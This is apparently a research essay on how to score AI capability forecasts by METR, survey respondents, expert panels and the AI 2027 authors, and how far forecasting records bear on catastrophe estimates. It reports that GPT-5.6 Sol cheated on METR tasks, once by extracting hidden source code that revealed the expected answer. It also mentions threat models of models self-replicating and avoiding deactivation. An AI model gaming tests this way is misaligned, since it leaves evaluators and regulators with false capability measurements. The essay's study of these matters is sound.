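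GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times to get a range of estimates for that horizon and for how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It moved the starting date back 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before the release, and then projected each resampled trend forward to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating would give an upper bound below 20 hours.

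A model from another company exceeded the ceiling of 13 hours 25 minutes before April. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours), according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If METR's method had been right for the whole industry, the chance of a result above the ceiling would have been about 2.5%. But the result is only some evidence against the method, because the method covered only OpenAI and the interval for Mythos extends well below the ceiling.

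It is hard to say whether OpenAI's own models stayed below the ceiling, because the answer depends on how METR counts cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three figures from METR for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June: about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if runs with cheating are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Two months after METR's target date, the model was either still under the ceiling or more than five times as high. METR considered none of the three figures robust. METR (2026) reports that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The treatment of cheating had mattered much less in November, when counting it as success raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon only to 3 hours 50 minutes.

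The November tasks were also too short to test the ceiling well. METR calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes excluding seven tasks that seemed faulty. Without the longer tasks METR added in January, a model well above the ceiling might have been hard to recognise.

METR's verdict has held up better than its upper limit. In October 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This measures the speed of progress, not of researchers, but it is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of researchers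 the previous spring.

The verdict still held because it depended only partly on the forecast. METR had argued that in some areas, reviewing and correcting AI-written code takes people more than a tenth of the time they would need to write it themselves. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require nearly full automation, which METR thought unlikely even with a 20-hour time horizon because AI agents usually do worse in real work than on benchmarks. The difference between a 13-hour and a 16-hour horizon hardly affected that argument. An evaluator can get a capability forecast wrong and still be right about the danger, and presumably the reverse can happen too.

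METR also named some hypothetical tasks that it expected agents to fail more than half the time, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or writing an efficient solver for ultimate tic-tac-toe. If someone had built these tasks in advance, anyone could have checked the prediction in April without a fitted curve.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In an informal poll late in 2025, about a dozen METR staff gave, on average, a 68% chance that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, which implies a median a little above 20 hours. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, published a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. By early March, Cotra was calling this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI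 capabilities (again)*.

The best available outcome for scoring the staff's two forecasts is the figure of one work week, or roughly 40 hours, in METR's November update. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks and, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the new measure counts, the forecasts have Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.50. Their average of 0.30 is slightly worse than the 0.25 the staff would have scored by forecasting 50% both times.

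Cotra's forecast looks better now than it did to Cotra in March. An outcome near the 80th percentile is unremarkable, since one in five outcomes should fall above the 80th percentile of a well-calibrated forecast. In March, Cotra guessed that the true figure for tasks like those in METR's old suite would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. That guess now looks too high, although the November figure comes from a different set of tasks.

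Most of the difficulty was in choosing which past trend to extend. Cotra later worked out what several trends would have implied, starting from a horizon of about five hours at the beginning of 2026:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
| Cotra's rule of thumb | six months | about 20 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | about 43 hours |
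| 2025 only | 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

Anyone who extended the trend seen since 2024 would have beaten both Cotra and METR's staff. But in January it wasn't obvious that this faster trend would last, and a forecaster who always trusts the latest year will be badly wrong when a burst of progress ends. Cotra knew about the faster trend and raised the median forecast from 20 to 24 hours because of it, which in hindsight was too little.

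The cheating problem would have made Cotra's forecast impossible to grade fairly in June. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3, 71 or 270 hours, depending on the method of counting. The first figure was below the forecast's 20th percentile, and the other two were far above its 80th.

### A survey of 421 forecasters and a statistical method

The AI 2025 survey, run by the newsletter publisher AI Digest, is a broader record, with forecasts from 421 people at the start of 2025 of benchmark scores, risk levels and social effects for the end of that year. Most were recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

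Apollo Research published forecasts for January 2026 on three of the same benchmarks, using the statistical method described earlier, which predicts scores from release dates. The table compares the survey's median answers and Apollo's forecasts with the best scores Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 is the level of human experts. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics.

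| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Survey median | Apollo Research | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | no forecast | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | no forecast | 40.7% |

Survey respondents forecast RE-Bench and FrontierMath scores well, and they correctly predicted that scores on Cybench and OSWorld would rise sharply. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was 7.1 percentage points too high. A forecast that the score would stay at 71.7% would have been 9.2 points too low, so the median was only about two points closer than this crude baseline.

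Apollo's method was slightly more accurate than the crowd on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, even though it used no information about how any particular model worked. Its forecast for RE-Bench was much worse, but it assumed a basic scaffold, while the outcome is the best score anyone had reported. Apollo expected models to reach expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that level by the end of 2025, at least on the five of the seven problems that the best reported score covers. Apollo deserves little credit for an interval that contained the outcome, because the interval was nearly eight years wide.

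The researchers at Apollo had warned that their method left out recent gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem, and some of them thought this made the forecasts too conservative. The forecast for Cybench did turn out to be too conservative, but the one for SWE-bench Verified did not.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some had not extrapolated the trend at all. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract scrutiny. A forecaster could have made that mistake about the companies' behaviour while understanding the models perfectly. A few respondents also gave RE-Bench forecasts above 1.82, roughly the highest possible score. An organiser could catch such errors by showing the possible range next to the question.

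Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecaster's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group that expected them later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck. A year of benchmark questions therefore gave little evidence about which group has the better long-run view.

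### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. OpenAI raised the first three levels. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its risk framework, so the organisers declared that question void.

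The median forecasts for the three surviving questions have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If the organisers had instead resolved the persuasion question as "no", on the grounds that OpenAI never raised that level, the average over four questions would have been 0.233, which is better than the 50% baseline. With so few questions, the decision about one abolished category determined whether the forecasters beat that baseline.

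The largest error was about chemical and biological risks. Many respondents doubted that models would help experts create new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also meet the threshold by giving meaningful help to people with basic training, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. Two studies of biology forecasts, discussed later, found errors in the same direction.

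Forecasts of AI's wider effects were also mixed. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. One reason was that the survey gave respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, so a current figure would have raised their forecasts to at most about $19 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

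However, respondents overestimated how much the public would care, even though they knew a lot about AI and took its risks seriously. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. An evaluator could similarly overestimate how strongly a government will react to a dangerous test result.

### An expert panel on hard programming problems

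The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked the panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

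The error is real but less dramatic than it sounds. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the set's 15 problems. According to a reader's comment on FRI's post, the four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems. By that count, the best single model went from one problem to five, but the number of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from three to five.

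The wording of the question made low forecasts especially risky. The benchmark's problems change over time, and FRI says the question will resolve at 33% or higher even if later scores are lower, so the outcome is the highest of many noisy scores. Because one extra problem adds almost seven percentage points, a forecaster should expect the year's highest score to be well above the typical one. Some of the experts may have predicted the typical score.

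Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts on most of the panel's questions. Where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. An earlier FRI study found that both groups had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, so general forecasting skill does not seem to have prevented this error.

### One scenario, opposite grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by 2027. They included many specific predictions so that they could check the scenario later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario, but 74.5% in reality. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

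Even this careful self-assessment involved choices that changed the grade. The AI Futures Project arrived at 65% by weighting each category of prediction equally. Weighting each prediction equally would have produced an average of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the project did not want that subject to dominate. It also found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace in its original model but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph it had published. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

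By November 2026 the same group had changed its mind about the scenario's speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed with METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. They concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, which they had not expected. The group member with the shortest timelines had previously given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human AI researchers before 2029. Everyone in the group now thinks it will probably happen in 2027.

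Less than two weeks later, Naam published almost the opposite assessment. He used the same company data as in his comparison with benchmark horizons and found that the scenario's 80% time horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

Both assessments could be correct. Lifland and colleagues used an estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, while Naam looked at the length of tasks that AI reliably completes for staff at OpenAI and Google. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks well. But someone could praise or attack *AI 2027* by choosing whichever measure suited them, so forecasters need to name their measure in advance if their forecasts are to be scored.

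### What a list of misses proves

Lists of failed AI forecasts are easy to compile, but they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because even good forecasters should miss often. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives twenty 80% ranges, about four outcomes will fall outside them, and a critic who writes only about those four can make the forecaster look incompetent. People are also more likely to repeat a forecast that failed spectacularly than one that was roughly right.

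Ten of the forecasts described above are medians for a numerical quantity, and eight of those were too low. The ten are the METR staff poll, Cotra's forecast, five benchmark forecasts and two social forecasts from the AI 2025 survey, and the expert panel's programming forecast. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, eight or more would be too low about 5% of the time. But most of them depend on the pace of AI progress, so the result is weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it would be if they were independent.

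SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because Apollo Research, the survey respondents and the AI Futures Project all overestimated scores on it. Some respondents had expected companies to work especially hard on such a prominent test. Epoch AI found the shortfall slightly puzzling because the many models it had tested had collectively solved 87% of the problems, though no single model had solved that many. Raising every forecast in response to the other misses would have made the forecasts for this benchmark even worse.

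There is a reasonable case for modestly raising forecasts of AI capabilities, but widening the range is safer. Cotra could have kept the median at 24 hours and raised the 80th percentile from 40 to 60 hours, which would have allowed for the faster trend without predicting it.

### What an evaluator should be able to beat

An evaluator who has tested a model privately should be able to forecast its later results better than someone who has seen only public scores. Forecasting from public scores can take little effort, but the methods can give inconsistent results, as Claude Mythos Preview shows. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) combined many benchmark scores into one measure of ability and compared this measure with METR's time horizons for 19 earlier models. On 7 April, he predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. On 8 May, METR added its own result to its page,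 which was at least 16 hours.

Another public extrapolation, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, started from the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 and arrived at 87 hours for Mythos, well above the top of METR's interval. An evaluator who had forecast 25 hours would have scored well against this extrapolation but poorly against the first. Organisers therefore have to choose the baseline before the result is known, preferably by publishing the code that will calculate the baseline.

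Crowd forecasts can provide another baseline, though they are not always hard to beat. Before METR published its figure for Opus 4.6, respondents to an informal Twitter poll predicted a horizon of 7.9 hours on average. METR's corrected estimate was about 12 hours.

AI forecasting systems are probably the most useful baseline for the next few years. In the Metaculus contest described earlier, the ten best systems were statistically indistinguishable from ten professional forecasters in summer 2026. They are cheap enough to run on hundreds of questions the day a model comes out. The contest covered many subjects, so it does not show how well these systems forecast AI progress in particular. An organiser could test this by giving one system the same questions as the evaluators, with access to everything public but none of the private test results.

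To express how much better an evaluator does, organisers can use a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{evaluator's average Brier score}}{\text{baseline's average Brier score}}$$

A skill score of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. Suppose two of ten models turn out to have a large hidden ability. A baseline forecast of 20% for every model has a Brier score of 0.16. If an evaluator forecasts 60% for three models, including the right two, and 5% for the other seven, their Brier score is about 0.07 and their skill score is 0.56.

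A good score may still be due to the evaluator's skill at forecasting rather than to its testing. Organisers can check by asking for each forecast twice, first when the evaluator has only public information and again after the tests. If the score improves from 0.15 to 0.07, the testing helped. Weeks of private access added nothing on these questions if the score was already 0.07 before the tests.

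An evaluator who repeatedly fails to beat the baseline may be running uninformative tests or misreading good ones. Giving the test results to another forecaster would help show which. If that forecaster beats the baseline, the results contain useful information that the evaluator is missing. If nobody can forecast better with the results than without them, the tests are probably not worth delaying a release by two weeks, at least for forecasting.

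Capability tests may still be worth running even if a trend line forecasts just as well. Donahue's baseline forecast depended on METR's measurements of earlier models, which took years of expensive testing. If evaluators stopped testing, the trend line would soon be out of date. Testing can also detect a sudden break in the trend, which METR said in November 2025 it could not rule out. Organisers could score evaluators' ability to anticipate such breaks by asking them, for each new model, how likely its result is to fall outside the trend's 95% interval. The trend line always implies a 5% chance, but an evaluator with real insight should be able to say when the chance is higher.

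Some abilities have almost no trend to extrapolate, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR uses as a task. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, according to Faisal. A year earlier, METR's staff would have placed every model clearly below the standard they wanted. There are only a few tasks like this, so the speed of improvement is hard to predict. An evaluator who forecast it well would have shown skill beyond extrapolating trends.

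A regulator has good reason to pay for an evaluator's measurements. But until the evaluator's forecasts have beaten a baseline chosen in advance, the regulator has little reason to prefer them to a free extrapolation from those measurements.

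## Why accuracy on questions that resolve might or might not carry over to catastrophe

Suppose an evaluator has beaten the baseline for two years on questions about retests and successor models. A regulator then asks how likely a release is to lead to mass deaths, and the evaluator says 0.05%. How much the evaluator's record supports that estimate depends on carry-over, the degree to which accuracy on proxy questions indicates accuracy on target questions.

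Accuracy on questions that resolve might carry over to catastrophe because forecasters bring the same habits to every question. Someone whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time is probably overconfident on other subjects too. Someone who doesn't change a forecast after three surprising test results may be just as slow to react to signs of misuse. Knowledge of AI also matters, and there is little reason to trust an evaluator about the harm models could cause if they are repeatedly wrong about what models can do.

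There is some evidence that forecasting skill is general, at least among AI models. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations trade and fight. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.95 with their scores on real-world forecasting leaderboards. But each comparison covered only four to six models, and some of the agreement may reflect general ability, since the game scores also correlated at 0.76 with an index of general capability.

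### Two evaluators who tie on everything that resolves

For a catastrophe that requires a particular capability,

$$P(\text{catastrophe})=P(\text{capability})\times P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{capability})$$

The last factor is the link estimate, the probability of catastrophe given the capability. Suppose two evaluators both give the capability a 50% chance, but one has a link estimate of 0.1% and the other 10%. Their forecasts of catastrophe are then 0.05% and 5%, a hundredfold difference. If the proxy questions are all about capabilities and the two evaluators agree on every one, they will still get identical scores under any scoring rule, however many questions they answer.

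*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts from two groups that nearly agreed about AI capabilities but disagreed widely about catastrophe. One group was eleven "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, and the other was eleven "concerned" participants, all experts in the field. The skeptics' median chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. Their median chances of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 were 0.12% and 20%. If the catastrophe requires AI that powerful, the implied chance of catastrophe given such AI is roughly 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group, about 170 times as high.

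The two groups spent eight weeks on the project and could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. A benchmark score provides little evidence on the questions they disagreed about: whether AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond.

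Even one person's estimate of how evaluation results affect the risk of catastrophe can be very uncertain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated a 0.15% yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. Righetti then assumed that a trial finds AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that an expert panel judges that AI helps people produce satisfactory attack plans. Given both results, the estimate rises to about 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.15% to about 13%.

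The top of that range is about 85 times the bottom, even though the evaluation results are fixed. The rest of the estimate depends on factors such as how many people would try, how often the authorities would stop them and whether an outbreak would spread. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) gave a median estimate of 0.6% for the same scenario.

(Since an epidemic of this kind could also happen without AI, the full formula needs a second term for the case where the capability is absent. With a 50% chance of the capability, Righetti's figures give about 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.15%, or roughly 0.6% a year.)

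When link estimates are this uncertain, better capability forecasts improve the target forecast very little. Suppose evaluators are typically off by a factor of 1.5 on the capability and 10 on the link, and the errors are independent. On a logarithmic scale the variances add, so the capability error accounts for about 3% of the variance in the target forecast's error. Perfect capability forecasts would reduce the typical error on the target from a factor of about 10.4 to 10.

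### How far a record should change expectations

A simple statistical model shows how much a regulator should expect from an evaluator with a good record. Let *z* be how many standard deviations the evaluator's record is above average. Let *k* be the record's reliability, the share of the variation between records that comes from differences in skill rather than luck. Let *r* be the correlation between skill on proxy questions and skill on target questions.

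The record has a correlation of √*k* with real skill on proxy questions. If luck on the proxy questions has nothing to do with skill on the target, the record has a correlation of *r*√*k* with target skill. Assuming a linear relationship,

$$E[\text{target skill}\mid\text{record}=z]=r\sqrt{k}\,z$$

With *r* = 0.3, *k* = 0.5 and *z* = 2, this gives 0.42. For an evaluator with a better record than about 98% of its peers, the best guess is therefore around the 66th percentile on the target. If skills are normally distributed, this evaluator still has a one in three chance of being worse than average on the target.

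| *r* | *k* | Expected target skill when *z* = 2 | Chance of being better than average on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 74% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 87% |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.42 | 33% |

Doubling the number of independent questions would raise *k* from 0.5 to 0.67, which barely helps. Even an unlimited number of questions, which would bring *k* to 1, would help much less than raising *r* to 0.7. So once organisers have a reasonably reliable record, they would do better to look for proxy questions that resemble the target than to add more questions.

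Organisers can estimate *k* by splitting a record in half and comparing the halves, but nobody can measure *r* directly for catastrophes, because that would require knowing who was right about them. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration.

### What would raise or lower the correlation

Accuracy on two questions should be more strongly correlated when the questions are about similar things. An evaluator who predicts hacking tests well probably has some advantage in predicting next year's losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a smaller one in predicting human extinction by 2100. Evaluators who keep seeing test results can also correct their mistakes about tests, but they get no similar feedback on their estimates of the link between capabilities and catastrophe.

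Accuracy on proxy questions probably correlates less with accuracy on catastrophes because catastrophes are rare. The best proxy questions for scoring have a fair chance of going either way, so they give little practice at telling a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. Karger and colleagues suggest training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise with probabilities below 1%. Adversaries are a further problem because they can change their plans when defenders block one route, whereas a fixed test stays the same after someone forecasts the result.

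The most worrying evidence is that more capable models can be worse at forecasting further ahead. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked AI models for full probability distributions on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. One dataset covered 1,339 measles outbreak seasons in American states before the vaccine. More capable models were more accurate when forecasting two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy, but less accurate at 20 weeks, where the correlation was −0.41.

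The more capable models detected the rapid growth and extended it too far, which raised the top of their forecast ranges. This did not happen with a synthetic series that grew linearly before a similar drop. Knowledge of the subject did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s might end with a currency reform, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

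This isn't a direct measurement of *r*, because Merrill and colleagues ranked the models by general capability, not by their short-run forecasting records. They also studied only AI models, and human evaluators may behave differently. But AI progress is itself a fast-growing trend that could break, so an evaluator who has forecast well six months ahead by extrapolating it could forecast badly ten years ahead. Brier scores on single thresholds might not reveal this. In a strategy-game dataset, the more capable models had better Brier scores even though their full distributions were worse at long range.

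### Asking for the target forecast conditionally

The main attempt to strengthen the link is to ask evaluators for the target forecast twice, once assuming that a proxy question resolves "yes" and once assuming that it resolves "no". The two evaluators who tied on every proxy question would then have to disclose their link estimates of 0.1% and 10%. They could also say which results would change their minds.

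The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds the most, which it calls cruxes. It measures a crux by its "value of information". Let *U* be the catastrophe, *C* the event in the crux question, and *H*(*p*) the log score that forecasters expect when they honestly report a probability *p*. Then

$$\mathrm{VOI}=H(P(U))-P(C)\,H(P(U|C))-P(\text{not }C)\,H(P(U|\text{not }C))$$

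This is the improvement in log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer to the crux question. Dividing it by *H*(*P*(*U*)) gives a percentage of the maximum, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the crux event a 35% chance. A "yes" would move her catastrophe forecast to 28% and a "no" to 15.7%. The expected improvement is only about 2% of the maximum, even though these changes in her forecast seem substantial.

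The skeptics and the concerned participants helped produce about 250 ideas for cruxes, then made forecasts on a few dozen of them. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. A "yes" would raise the median skeptic's forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would be 25%, so most of the disagreement would remain. Taking both possible answers into account, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the question to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants.

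Each group's most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted AI alignment researchers. Six other questions, including whether the US government would require testing before deployment, had no informational value for the median member of either group.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They wrote 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of human extinction from AI. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on forecasting platforms. The most informative question overall reached 6.34% of the maximum, while no platform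 question exceeded 0.28%.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and be met with an ineffective response. It is informative because it concerns a smaller disaster of the same kind, but that also makes it slow to resolve and unlikely to resolve "yes", so it would be a poor question for grading evaluators. Test results come in faster but seem to change people's forecasts of catastrophe much less.

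Conditional forecasts let organisers check whether evaluators update as they said they would. An evaluator who says a certain result would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but leaves it at 0.1% after that result occurs, should have to explain why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a biology trial for which forecasters recorded such conditional forecasts in advance.

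Organisers can also check whether an evaluator's probabilities are consistent. An evaluator who gives 50% for the capability, 10% for catastrophe if the capability arrives, and 2% for the catastrophe overall has made a mistake, because the first two imply at least 5%. Someone who could bet against the evaluator at all three probabilities could place a set of bets that guarantees a profit, known as a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest guaranteed profit against 15 AI models that forecast stock returns. Their method works without knowing the outcomes, so organisers could use it now on questions about catastrophe.

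The models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But consistency is a much weaker requirement than accuracy, since the evaluators with link estimates of 0.1% and 10% are both perfectly consistent even though at least one of them is badly wrong.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal one

A regulator deciding whether to block a model wants to know what difference blocking it would make. A conditional forecast may not show this, because the condition can be a sign of danger without causing it.

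Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, there is a 90% chance that a model passes a certain hacking test this year and a 10% chance of a catastrophe, whether or not one does. If progress is slow, the chances are 10% and 1%. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.1% if a model passes and 1.9% if none does. The test result is a useful warning that progress is fast, but in this example blocking the model that passed would not reduce the risk.

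Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read their conditional questions as being about only the condition's own effect or about everything the condition might reveal. They believe most participants chose the second reading. A forecaster who thinks a safety law would help might therefore still give a higher probability of catastrophe if the law passes, because legislators would probably pass it only if AI had become alarming.

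One remedy is to hold other factors constant. In the example, asking about fast and slow progress separately would show that the test result makes no difference within either case. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but potentially manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company is trying something similar, though no study shows how well it works.

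Conditional forecasts are hard to grade even when they concern ordinary events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes conditions that can occur after a forecast from counterfactual ones that nobody can observe, such as a release that a regulator blocked.

Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, apparently because they did not fully understand the task. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI forecasters were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement. This is a problem for proposals like Abaluck's, which rely on AI evaluators to make conditional forecasts of the risks of releasing a model with and without safeguards.

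Researchers can use strategy games to grade causal forecasts directly. They load a saved game, change one thing and compare what happens with and without the change, as both *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) and *CivWorldBench* do with Freeciv. In the main setting, most of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested predicted the direction of an effect better than chance. But all eleven predicted its size less accurately than a baseline that always forecast no effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after real edits as after placebo edits, which should make little or no difference.

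Those results also give a rough idea of how far ordinary forecasting skill carries over to causal questions. In the published scores for the main setting, accuracy at forecasting quantities in the undisturbed game has a correlation of about 0.5 with accuracy at predicting the direction of effects. The correlation falls to about 0.2 without Nemotron 3 Ultra, which did badly at both. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but only eighth at predicting the direction of effects, so the most accurate ordinary forecaster can be mediocre at causal questions. Eleven models playing one game can't settle the value of *r* for human evaluators.

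### A pilot that forecast the link itself

*METR's Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They forecast whether AI that can do AI research would make AI progress at least three times as fast before 2029, and whether such an acceleration would have extreme effects on society.

The two groups largely agreed about the first part. The experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to assume that evaluations showed AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. They would have learned much less from superhuman scores on RE-Bench, which has day-long tasks, partly because many already expected such scores by 2027. This suggests that a harder test can settle some disagreements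 that would remain after an easier one.

In the second part, by contrast, METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the condition meant. With only 18 participants, the exact medians are not very reliable.

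The pilot's most useful idea for scoring is to divide the link into steps, because some of them can resolve. Forecasters will be able to learn whether energy consumption doubled and, if someone convenes the expert panel that METR's definition of progress assumes, whether AI progress accelerated before 2029. Each step that resolves gives organisers a proxy question closer to the target. The last steps, such as whether an AI system or a terrorist would try to kill millions of people and succeed, will still go ungraded.

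### Does a bad record count for more than a good one?

The statistical model treats good and bad records symmetrically, so if a good record is too weak to certify an evaluator, an equally bad one seems too weak to disqualify them. With *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5, an evaluator two standard deviations below average on the record should be about 0.42 standard deviations below average on the target, with a one in three chance of being better than average on it.

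The decomposition further supports the asymmetry, because a good target forecast normally needs both a good capability forecast and a good link estimate. Suppose half of all evaluators are good at capability forecasts, a fifth are good at link estimates, and the two skills are unrelated. Then one evaluator in ten is good at both. If a record correctly shows whether an evaluator is good at capability forecasts 85% of the time, a good record raises the chance that the evaluator is good at both from 10% to 17%, and a bad record lowers it to 3%. So a bad record nearly rules out that the evaluator is good at both, but an evaluator with a good record is still probably bad at link estimates.

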